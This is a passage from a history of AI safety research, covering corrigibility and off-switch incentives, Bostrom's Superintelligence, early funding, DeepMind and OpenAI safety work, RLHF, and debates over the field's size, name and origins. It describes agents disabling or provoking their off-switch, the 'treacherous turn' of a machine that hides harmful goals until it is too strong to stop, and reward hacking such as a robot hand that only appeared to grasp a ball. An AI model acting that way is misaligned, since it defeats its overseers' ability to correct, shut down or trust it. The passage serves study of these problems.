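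An obvious answer is to build the machine so that it has no incentive to avoid being switched off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues from MIRI and FHI, including Armstrong and Yudkowsky, examined how difficult this is. They called an agent corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or shut it down.

Take an agent that expects 10 units of value from continuing its work and 4 from being switched off. If there is an even chance that its operators will press the switch, doing nothing is worth 7 units on average:

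0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

If it disables the switch, it is certain to get 10 units. It therefore has a reason to interfere as long as it loses less than 3 units by doing so. That reason comes entirely from the difference between the two values, not from any hostility toward its operators.

The designers can change the second number, but this creates new faults. If they raise it from 4 to 12, the agent does better by being switched off than by working, so it has a reason to make its operators press the switch, for example by frightening them.

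Suppose they set the number at exactly 10. The agent no longer cares which of the two happens while its work is worth 10. But imagine that it can choose a gamble with an even chance of 20 units or nothing. On average the gamble is also worth 10, so by itself it is no better than the safe plan. The switch makes it better, because after losing the gamble the agent can provoke its operators into switching it off and collect 10 instead of nothing:

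0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15

The agent will now take the gamble and force a shutdown if it loses. The switch insures the agent against losing, but it doesn't undo any damage the lost gamble did to other people.

Armstrong had suggested a subtler fix, in which the value of being switched off always adjusts to equal what the agent expects from continuing. An agent that has lost its gamble then gets nothing whether it continues or is switched off, so the switch no longer works as insurance. However, this agent also loses nothing if the switch breaks, so it has no reason to repair the switch or to put one into any other machine it builds. Soares and his colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

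The example shows why these researchers thought safety needed its own theory. An engineer who tried only the first correction might believe the problem was solved. But the result holds for agents that maximise expected value, and Burden points out that people have general intelligence without obviously doing so. The researchers assumed that advanced AI would maximise expected value, and before 2013 nobody had a system on which to test this.

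### What AI researchers made of it

The closest thing to an official response came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI, and its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In their interim report that August, Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman wrote that the panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The members still favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes.

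The report was short and gave little of the reasoning behind the panel's opinion, so it did not answer Good's or Omohundro's arguments step by step. The panel was also a selected group, so its opinion can't be taken as the field's. Still, leading AI researchers had looked at the problem and judged it unlikely to arise, which made a career in the subject harder to justify.

Other researchers were more sympathetic. In December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook. In an exchange published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told AI developers at FHI's conference to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

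Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* and worked for the Singularity Institute, but in 2010 he criticized the institute in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an AGI without first proving it safe would very probably destroy humanity. Goertzel accepted there was a risk but said the institute had never given a rigorous argument for "very probably". He expected people to learn how to make AGI safe by building and studying early versions of it. Yudkowsky doubted they would get the chance, because an AI that improved itself quickly might become dangerous before anyone could learn from a harmless early version. They disagreed largely about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and neither had direct evidence about that.

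The most detailed criticism came from a possible donor. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought the subject important. In GiveWell (2010) he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, but he did not recommend giving to the institute. The following year Tallinn told him that he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved abnormally. Tallinn conceded that nobody could assess the value of such tools while the gap between the present and the time when people would need them was unknown. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his worry. A tool designed many years too early may not fit the machines that people eventually build. (Yudkowsky had a different reason for caution, since in 2001 he had ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI not knowing something.)

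Karnofsky set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to a person, as a route planner does. He also thought that its disaster scenario required many separate assumptions to all be true. This kind of objection can be strong. If a disaster requires five things to happen, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only about 33%.

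Muehlhauser replied that the case for concern depended less on a single chain of events than critics supposed, because AI could cause a disaster in several ways. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined a system similar to the tool, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because its answers might manipulate its readers or describe plans with unforeseen effects. This argument does not rule out much weaker tools, for which Karnofsky's distinction remains a good one.

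Muehlhauser largely accepted Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's record. Before Karnofsky published it, Muehlhauser told him that his complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He said he was working on both problems. Karnofsky counted this response strongly in the institute's favour.

FHI faced a more basic doubt about whether AI safety contained any real science. Its researchers responded by regularly attending AI conferences and publishing there, which Sandberg believes helped make the subject credible. They also brought AI researchers to Oxford, including Russell, who gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted in September 2013.

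The Singularity Institute gave up most of its non-research work. It passed its teaching of rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and in December 2012 Singularity University, a separate body, took over its summits. MIRI (2013) says the institute agreed to change its name as part of that deal, to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. Histories differ on the date of the change, and Burden gives 2012. Researchers had told the institute's staff that working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" could feel awkward.

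## How did AI safety enter machine-learning research and AI companies?

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took that name in January 2013, hardly anyone who built AI systems for a living did research on controlling them. By the end of 2017, the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers, the University of California, Berkeley, had a centre for the subject, and people were testing safety methods on the kinds of learning systems the companies were building.

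### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Bostrom brought together arguments that he, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others had developed over the previous decade. He began with how fast a machine might go from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it, and expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

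Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises steeply enough, progress slows. The formula helped organise the debate about an intelligence explosion but could not settle it, because nobody had measured either quantity.

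Bostrom took seriously the possibility that the transition would last only days. A single project might then get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. What happened next would depend on its machine's goals, and if instrumental convergence holds, people might not survive.

He also explained why testing might not reveal the danger. A machine with harmful goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak, since its makers would otherwise correct it. It could act on those goals once it was too strong to stop. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". This possibility counts against Goertzel's hope that people could learn to make AGI safe by studying early versions. However, a machine would need considerable skill to plan such a deception, and its makers might catch a less skilful one trying.

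The book sold well, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter that August. Many AI researchers were unconvinced. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

GiveWell staff looked for good arguments against preparing for the risk and approached senior computer scientists. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the arguments they found as largely unconvincing. The staff agreed with Stuart Russell that many critics discussed conscious machines with negative emotions, when the worry was about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal. Ng made this mistake in his remark about evil, but his point about timing does not depend on it.

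Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more specific objection in a review of the book. He suggested telling the machine to do nothing that a group of admirable people, now dead, would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could learn their opinions from their biographies. But its designers would have to make it obey the instruction as well as understand it, and in 2014 nobody knew how to give a learning system such a goal. Davis's idea looks better now that developers can instruct language models in plain English, though the models do not always obey.

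GiveWell also had doubts. Chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, so machines might also move slowly through the range of human ability in other fields. Developers might build powerful tools for narrow tasks long before anyone built a broadly capable agent, and the risks might look quite different by then. GiveWell still favoured preparing because the scenario was plausible and the possible harm was extremely large.

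### A conference, a letter and $10 million

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer organisation in Boston, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, paid for the event (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Musk and DeepMind's three founders attended, along with university researchers and staff from the older safety institutes. The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a participant's statements without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI conference*, 2015). These rules let AI researchers discuss a subject with an awkward reputation without being named in the press.

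Most of the AI researchers at a conference on AI's future guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to an article on the news site Pressenza. The article concludes that it is prudent to start safety research now because it may take decades. The guesses may not represent the field, since they came from people who had agreed to attend the conference.

On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. According to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), the letter argued that rapid progress had made it timely to study how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015),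 and the count on the institute's page of the same title (2015) later reached 11,251.

The letter was mild enough for people to sign without believing in superintelligence. It even cited the AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose members had doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories meant to endorse research on that danger. It saw a reason for concern either way, because the signatories either thought the danger deserved research or belonged to a field whose experts were failing to examine it. GiveWell's reasoning therefore reveals little about what the signatories believed.

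A research-priorities document by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, FLI's president, accompanied the letter. It covered law, economics and four problems in computer science. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means ensuring that meeting the specification does not have unwanted effects. Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification but fail on validity. The other two were security against manipulation and human control of a running system. The document also dealt with unemployment and autonomous weapons, so researchers with different concerns could find something to work on.

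Musk then gave FLI $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This was a large sum for the field, since GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's FHI at about $1 million each.

FLI offered $6 million in its first round and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, had made AI risk a priority that March. Its staff, advised by the machine-learning researcher Dario Amodei, found more good proposals than FLI could afford and added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also explains that FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects would have left some of the later money unused, so the extra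 grant made shorter projects possible.

In July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million for 37 projects and kept Musk's other $4 million for later work. (The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the amount awarded at $6.5 million.) The largest grant, about $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy. AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, received $49,310, which was enough, with a little money from FHI, to employ a part-time researcher (Grace, *New funding for AI Impacts*, 2015). Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led projects on how machines could learn what people value. Other grants paid for work on AI that explains its decisions, on systems that notice unfamiliar situations, and on human control of weapons.

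Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but noted that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was somewhat under-represented. Most of the recent progress had come from this method. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals, possibly because the money was no longer worth the effort.

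Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed FLI's grant programme a year and a half after the projects began. By FLI's count, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy believed that the programme had made safety research seem more legitimate but was uncertain by how much. By then Open Philanthropy had become a major funder itself, granting about $5.6 million to Berkeley's new centre in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

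### Safety researchers in companies and at Berkeley

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had worried about the risks of advanced AI before he started the company, which Google bought in 2014. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on switching off machines that learn. Suppose a robot gets more reward for working outdoors, but its operator shuts it down and carries it inside whenever it rains. The interruptions reduce the reward it gets outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods already avoid this problem and that others could be modified to avoid it.

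By 2017 DeepMind had a technical safety group that included Legg and Jan Leike. That November the group published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments in which an agent could earn a high reward by behaving unsafely. Two standard learning agents failed to behave safely in them. Researchers could now compare methods on some problems that earlier writers had only described.

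Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. They wanted to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Like the founders of the Singularity Institute in 2000, they expected to make AI safer by building it themselves. Building AI gave OpenAI's safety researchers access to leading systems, but it also added a competitor to the race that Vinge and Yudkowsky had worried about. Amodei joined from Google in 2016 and led OpenAI's safety work.

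Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in August 2016 under Russell. Researchers there studied machines that try to satisfy a person's preferences without being certain what those preferences are. That uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let the person switch it off.

Suppose a robot thinks that its plan is equally likely to benefit its user by 10 units or to harm her by 8. If it acts at once, the expected value is 1:

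0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

If it lets her decide, and she knows which case is true, she will allow the good plan and switch the robot off before it carries out the bad one:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because the user's decision contains information that the robot lacks. In *Corrigibility* (2015), the difficulty was that the agent already knew how much it valued each outcome. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone disappears once it is sure that it knows best. The incentive also depends on the user's judgement. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

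### Five concrete problems

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems that others could start testing immediately. They limited themselves to accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. They thought talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, and they described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

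The robot may cause negative side effects if its objective leaves something out. For example, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Its designers could penalise breaking vases, but they cannot list everything worth protecting, which was also a weakness of Weld and Etzioni's softbots. Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the room, d(s, s0), the distance between the present state s and the starting state s0. But the robot would then also try to stop people from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even this can fail, because suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

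Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its camera or cover up the mess.

Scalable oversight deals with judgements that take too much effort for people to make often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. It can ask people whether they have lost something, but not about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a few answers.

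Safe exploration matters because a learning robot has to try things out. It can experiment with different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.

Finally, the robot has to cope with distributional shift, a difference between the conditions it trained in and those it meets later. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Confident errors are the worst kind. Speech-recognition systems often made them on noisy or accented speech, so Amodei and colleagues proposed training a system that could estimate its own reliability on unfamiliar recordings.

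None of the five problems required anyone to accept Bostrom's view of the future, and a machine-learning student could begin work on any of them. The acknowledgements also show how far the subject had spread. They include Legg, Sutskever, Peter Norvig and Google's Jeff Dean, as well as Dewey from FHI and Holden Karnofsky from Open Philanthropy. Christiano's FLI grant supported his part of the work.

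The narrow focus left out some safety problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), researchers tested the definitions of three of the problems against real cases and looked for aspects that such frameworks do not adequately address. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the list with a broader one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes monitoring AI systems and protecting the setting where people use them, for example against cyberattacks.

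### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. A formula called the reward function usually calculates the reward. This works for games with a score, but it is hard to write a formula for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the formula with one that a computer learns from people's judgements. The method has four steps:

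1. The agent acts in a simulated environment, at first almost at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equally good or say that they can't be compared.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people prefer.
4. The agent learns by reinforcement to earn more of the reward that this model predicts. Its new behaviour supplies more clips for people to compare.

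All these steps continue throughout training. To fit the reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a clip's chance of winning depends on its total predicted reward. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the model gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2, it predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, which is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The error is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Chess ratings similarly predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

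To save time, the team trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

People took three to five seconds to make an average comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons from people, agents learned a good deal on most games but failed to finish the first level of Q*bert. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped the agent more than the game's own score did. The curves for human feedback come from single runs, so small differences between them are not reliable.

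In the more important test, which had no known reward function, one of the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Human supervision no longer cost far more than computing, so the method was practical for large systems.

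It also failed in some experiments. When the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning, one agent learned to avoid losing points in the game Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the aim. In another experiment, which OpenAI described on its website, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball moved between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to hold it. This can happen because people reward what looks good to them, even when it isn't what they want.

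The first extensions of the method were also for games. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes one by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who first trained the agent on human demonstrations. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2020 they used it to train models that summarised online posts. The model's written answers replaced the clips. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discouraged odd text that the reward model happened to score highly.

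In 2022, OpenAI's results with InstructGPT supported general use of the method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed that November. The method had begun as safety research, but it also made language models much easier to sell, and it became standard among chatbot developers.

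### Why the subject became acceptable

Progress in deep learning seems to have come before AI safety entered machine-learning research. A neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and DeepMind's programs had learned to play Atari games from the screen by the end of 2013. The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference cited rapid progress as their reason for acting. The new systems also included learning agents on which people could test safety methods, and neither Good nor even MIRI had had such agents.

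Support from senior researchers came next and helped bring in money. Musk said the open letter had prompted his gift, although he had been worried about AI for some time. Norvig and Legg commented on a draft, and an unusual safety paper would hardly have received their comments ten years earlier.

Money probably mattered more for universities and non-profits than for companies. FLI paid for work that might not have found another funder, but few of its grants concerned deep learning, and companies employed most of the people who wrote the two best-known papers. With more money in 2005, institutes could have hired more philosophers and mathematicians, but no amount of funding would have let them run the experiments of 2017.

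### How large the field has become

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase in research from 2015. Work on making AI systems understandable contributed most to the growth, while hardly anyone wrote about AI policy before 2018. The researchers defined the field broadly, including fairness and privacy. Decision trees and fuzzy systems also each appear more than 900 times in the papers' keywords, which suggests that many of the papers had little to do with controlling advanced AI. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that growth in the number of journals may have inflated the trend, while unpublished work, including most of MIRI's, is not counted.

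The most detailed recent estimate of how many people work on AI safety comes from McAleese, a software engineer who published a count of AI safety organisations and their staff in September 2025. He found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, compared with 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, doubling roughly every 3.6 years.

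These figures are rough. McAleese counted only people at organisations he had identified, so he missed many university researchers and Chinese groups. He listed 10 people at Berkeley's centre, but a staff member there put the number at about 18. He also overcounted in places. His technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and his other list includes some policy institutes that spend much of their time on other subjects.

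The largest team on McAleese's list is at the British government's AI Safety Institute, with an estimated 50 technical safety staff, compared with 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. Britain announced the institute in November 2023, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up institutes in 2024, and the European Union opened its AI Office that year. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names in 2025, when the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

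## When did serious AI safety research begin?

AI safety research began sometime between 1960 and 2016, depending on what counts as a beginning. The first warnings came decades before the first technical method, and people had worked on the problem full time for about ten years before the field got its present name. The table uses six tests for when the field began. Roman Yampolskiy, who appears in it, is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

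| Test | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First published argument | 1960 | Wiener's *Science* article on machines that people cannot interrupt in time |
| First technical paper | 1994 | Weld and Etzioni's safeguards for softbots |
| First full-time organisation | 2000 | Singularity Institute |
| First university institute | 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| First use of the name | 2010 or 2011 | Yampolskiy's "AI Safety Engineering" |
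| First agenda by mainstream machine-learning researchers | 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |

### Who named the field?

According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), Yampolskiy coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", or "AI Safety" for short, in 2010 to name a kind of research he was advocating. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) He presented his ideas at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. Before that, according to the paper, the usual names were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI".

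Yampolskiy and Spellchecker claim that Yampolskiy was, as far as they know, the first to use the phrase "AI safety" in a peer-reviewed publication and the one who made it popular, though they allow that somebody may have used it informally before. Later accounts leave out these qualifications. The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) and the Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) both say he coined the term in a 2011 publication. The foundation identifies the publication as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*, which Yampolskiy presented at a conference in Thessaloniki, Greece.

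He could have thought of the phrase in 2010 and published it a year later, so the two dates don't conflict. But only the 2011 date has a public record, and we have only his word for 2010. His employer and a foundation that gave him an award are not independent sources, since both may have relied on what he told them.

The closest earlier use is M. Rodd's 1995 engineering journal article *Safe AI—is this possible?*, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite. Its title has the same two ideas in a different order. Nobody seems to have found an earlier published use of the exact phrase, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because "AI" and "safety" are ordinary words that anyone on the mailing lists of the early 2000s could have put together.

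Getting people to use a name also matters more than coining it. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, still used "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda in October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by late November. People close to the institute recall that Stuart Russell had suggested the word "aligned". In *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute recalls that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

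This is one insider's memory of other people's motives, which are hard to know. But the date fits other evidence. The web pages Yampolskiy and Spellchecker listed to show that the name had caught on came mostly from 2014 to 2016.

Some of the people who had wanted the broader name "AI safety" later began to say "AI existential safety", because the broader name no longer made clear that they were worried about extinction. For a historian, "AI safety" is therefore a poor search term. It misses nearly everything before 2011 and brings in a great deal after 2015 that has little to do with what Good or Yudkowsky feared.

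### An older beginning in engineering

In a rival history, AI safety has no starting date of its own because it continues work that engineers were already doing. Safety engineers look for the ways a system could hurt people, estimate how likely each one is, and change the design. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a changing system, such as an aircraft in gusty wind, within set limits. Researchers in robust machine learning try to make programs that still work when their data are wrong, unusual or deliberately misleading.

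In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) supported this history with a systematic review of research papers. They worried that equating AI safety with existential risk would drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and would make people who doubt the risk of extinction resist safety measures in general.

The two researchers searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic papers, on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with designing, training, running or removing a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then read the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give a clear need for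 safe AI as part of their motivation, or that applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about one in seven.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. From the most common to the least, they were:

1. noise and outliers, such as training pictures with the wrong labels
2. lack of monitoring, including models whose inner workings nobody understands
3. system misspecification, where designers choose the wrong requirements or settings
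4. lack of control enforcement, for example when an agent's goals differ from people's preferences
5. unsafe exploration by agents that learn through trial and error
6. adversarial attacks, in which somebody designs an input to fool the system
7. non-stationary distributions, meaning conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, which includes machines that resist correction.

The few papers that deal directly with existential risk are in the last and smallest group. By this count, the problem the Singularity Institute focused on is a small part of AI safety.

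In the review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which words tend to occur together in titles and abstracts. They found four clusters and matched each to an older discipline. Work on agents that must respect constraints resembles control theory, work on classifiers that tolerate bad data resembles reliability engineering, and research on attacks resembles cybersecurity. The largest cluster, on trust, accountability and harm to people, reminded them of safety in aviation and medicine. They concluded that AI safety grew naturally out of technological safety.

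But similar work doesn't show that one field grew out of another, because people can work on similar problems without learning from each other. The review compares topics and vocabulary but doesn't trace who learned from whom. The early institutes don't seem to have borrowed much. Yudkowsky hardly cited earlier work, and Bostrom came to AI through existential risk. Wiener is the better link, because his cybernetics was closely related to control theory. Machine-learning researchers made a second link around 2016, when they brought their own field's methods to the subject.

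The search terms are also a problem. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and many people who use it have never called their work AI safety. The requirement about motivation should have removed most of their papers, but evidently did not remove all of them. One of the 11 papers from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began following citations is *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), on how to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Andrew Ng, who later dismissed worries about evil AI, wrote it with Russell years before Russell became known for his work on safety. The paper became useful to safety researchers, but that does not make it an early piece of safety research.

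The omissions matter even more for dating the start of serious AI safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that grew out of LessWrong. The early researchers published largely on such forums and on their institutes' own websites, so any search of academic databases will make the early institutes look marginal, whatever they contributed.

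The same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, later partly checked this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and about 35 organisations, including MIRI, FHI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but still left out blog posts. In the enlarged set of 1,780 papers, system misspecification was the most common risk, and noise and outliers ranked much lower than before.

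So the review's best-known result depended on where its authors had searched. It is harder to say how much the missing institutes mattered, because the new set also extended to July 2025 and one of the researchers relabelled every paper using only its title and abstract. Superintelligence isn't central in the new ranking either. Most of the work on misspecification was about poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and unreliable benchmarks.

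*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) offers a reasonable compromise. It traces AI safety back to safety engineering, among other traditions, but dates its start as a formal field to the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems in practice. Some of the methods are much older than the field.

### How the definition moves the dates

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad sense of "AI safety" and reject two narrower definitions. The first, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, is the narrow sense, which is wholly or mainly about future catastrophes. The second, the Engineering Conception, limits the field to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

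They judge a definition by whether it explains what typical projects in the field have in common and whether using it would help reduce harm. If people define the field by catastrophe, governments seeking advice on AI safety may not think to ask experts on bias or privacy. Defining it by engineering leaves out Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and proposals to license the largest models, although people work on both to prevent harm.

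The choice of definition also changes the history. The Catastrophic Conception excludes Weld and Etzioni's work on softbots, because losing files is not a catastrophe. The Engineering Conception includes that work but excludes Good's and most of Bostrom's. The broad definition includes all of it, along with any attempt to protect people's privacy or prevent unfair decisions by early AI programs, and it is doubtful that anyone could find the first such attempt.

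Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case for using the broad definition in funding and policy. But their argument is about what people should mean by "AI safety" now, not what researchers meant by it in 2000. Someone who accepts it can still ask who first studied the loss of control over advanced machines.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make one historical claim, that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Their evidence is a statement by MIRI, which took that name in 2013, two years after Yampolskiy's paper. The title of his paper suggests a more mixed origin, since the phrase first appeared there as part of "Safety Engineering". Harding and Kirk-Giannini also list a 2013 paper he co-wrote among those that connect AI safety with safety engineering. But he also feared that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be irrecoverable, so the phrase probably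 had both narrow meanings, safety engineering and preventing catastrophe, from the start.

### A field or a community?

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the people in AI safety rather than the ideas. They described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which began to form in the early 2000s. In their account, it grew out of overlapping circles of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time; longtermists, who consider influencing the far future a moral priority; and scholars of existential risk.

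Ahmed and her colleagues found four activities that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. She then builds language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers the community has posted online. In 2022, a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, put a large amount of money into the community. The community survived FTX's bankruptcy later that year.

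One test of whether a field has begun is whether newcomers can learn it, find paid work in it, and argue with others in a common vocabulary. By that test, AI safety began during the 2000s. Burden also places the start of formal work in that decade, when researchers turned from speculation about the future to decision theory and began to model AI systems as rational agents.

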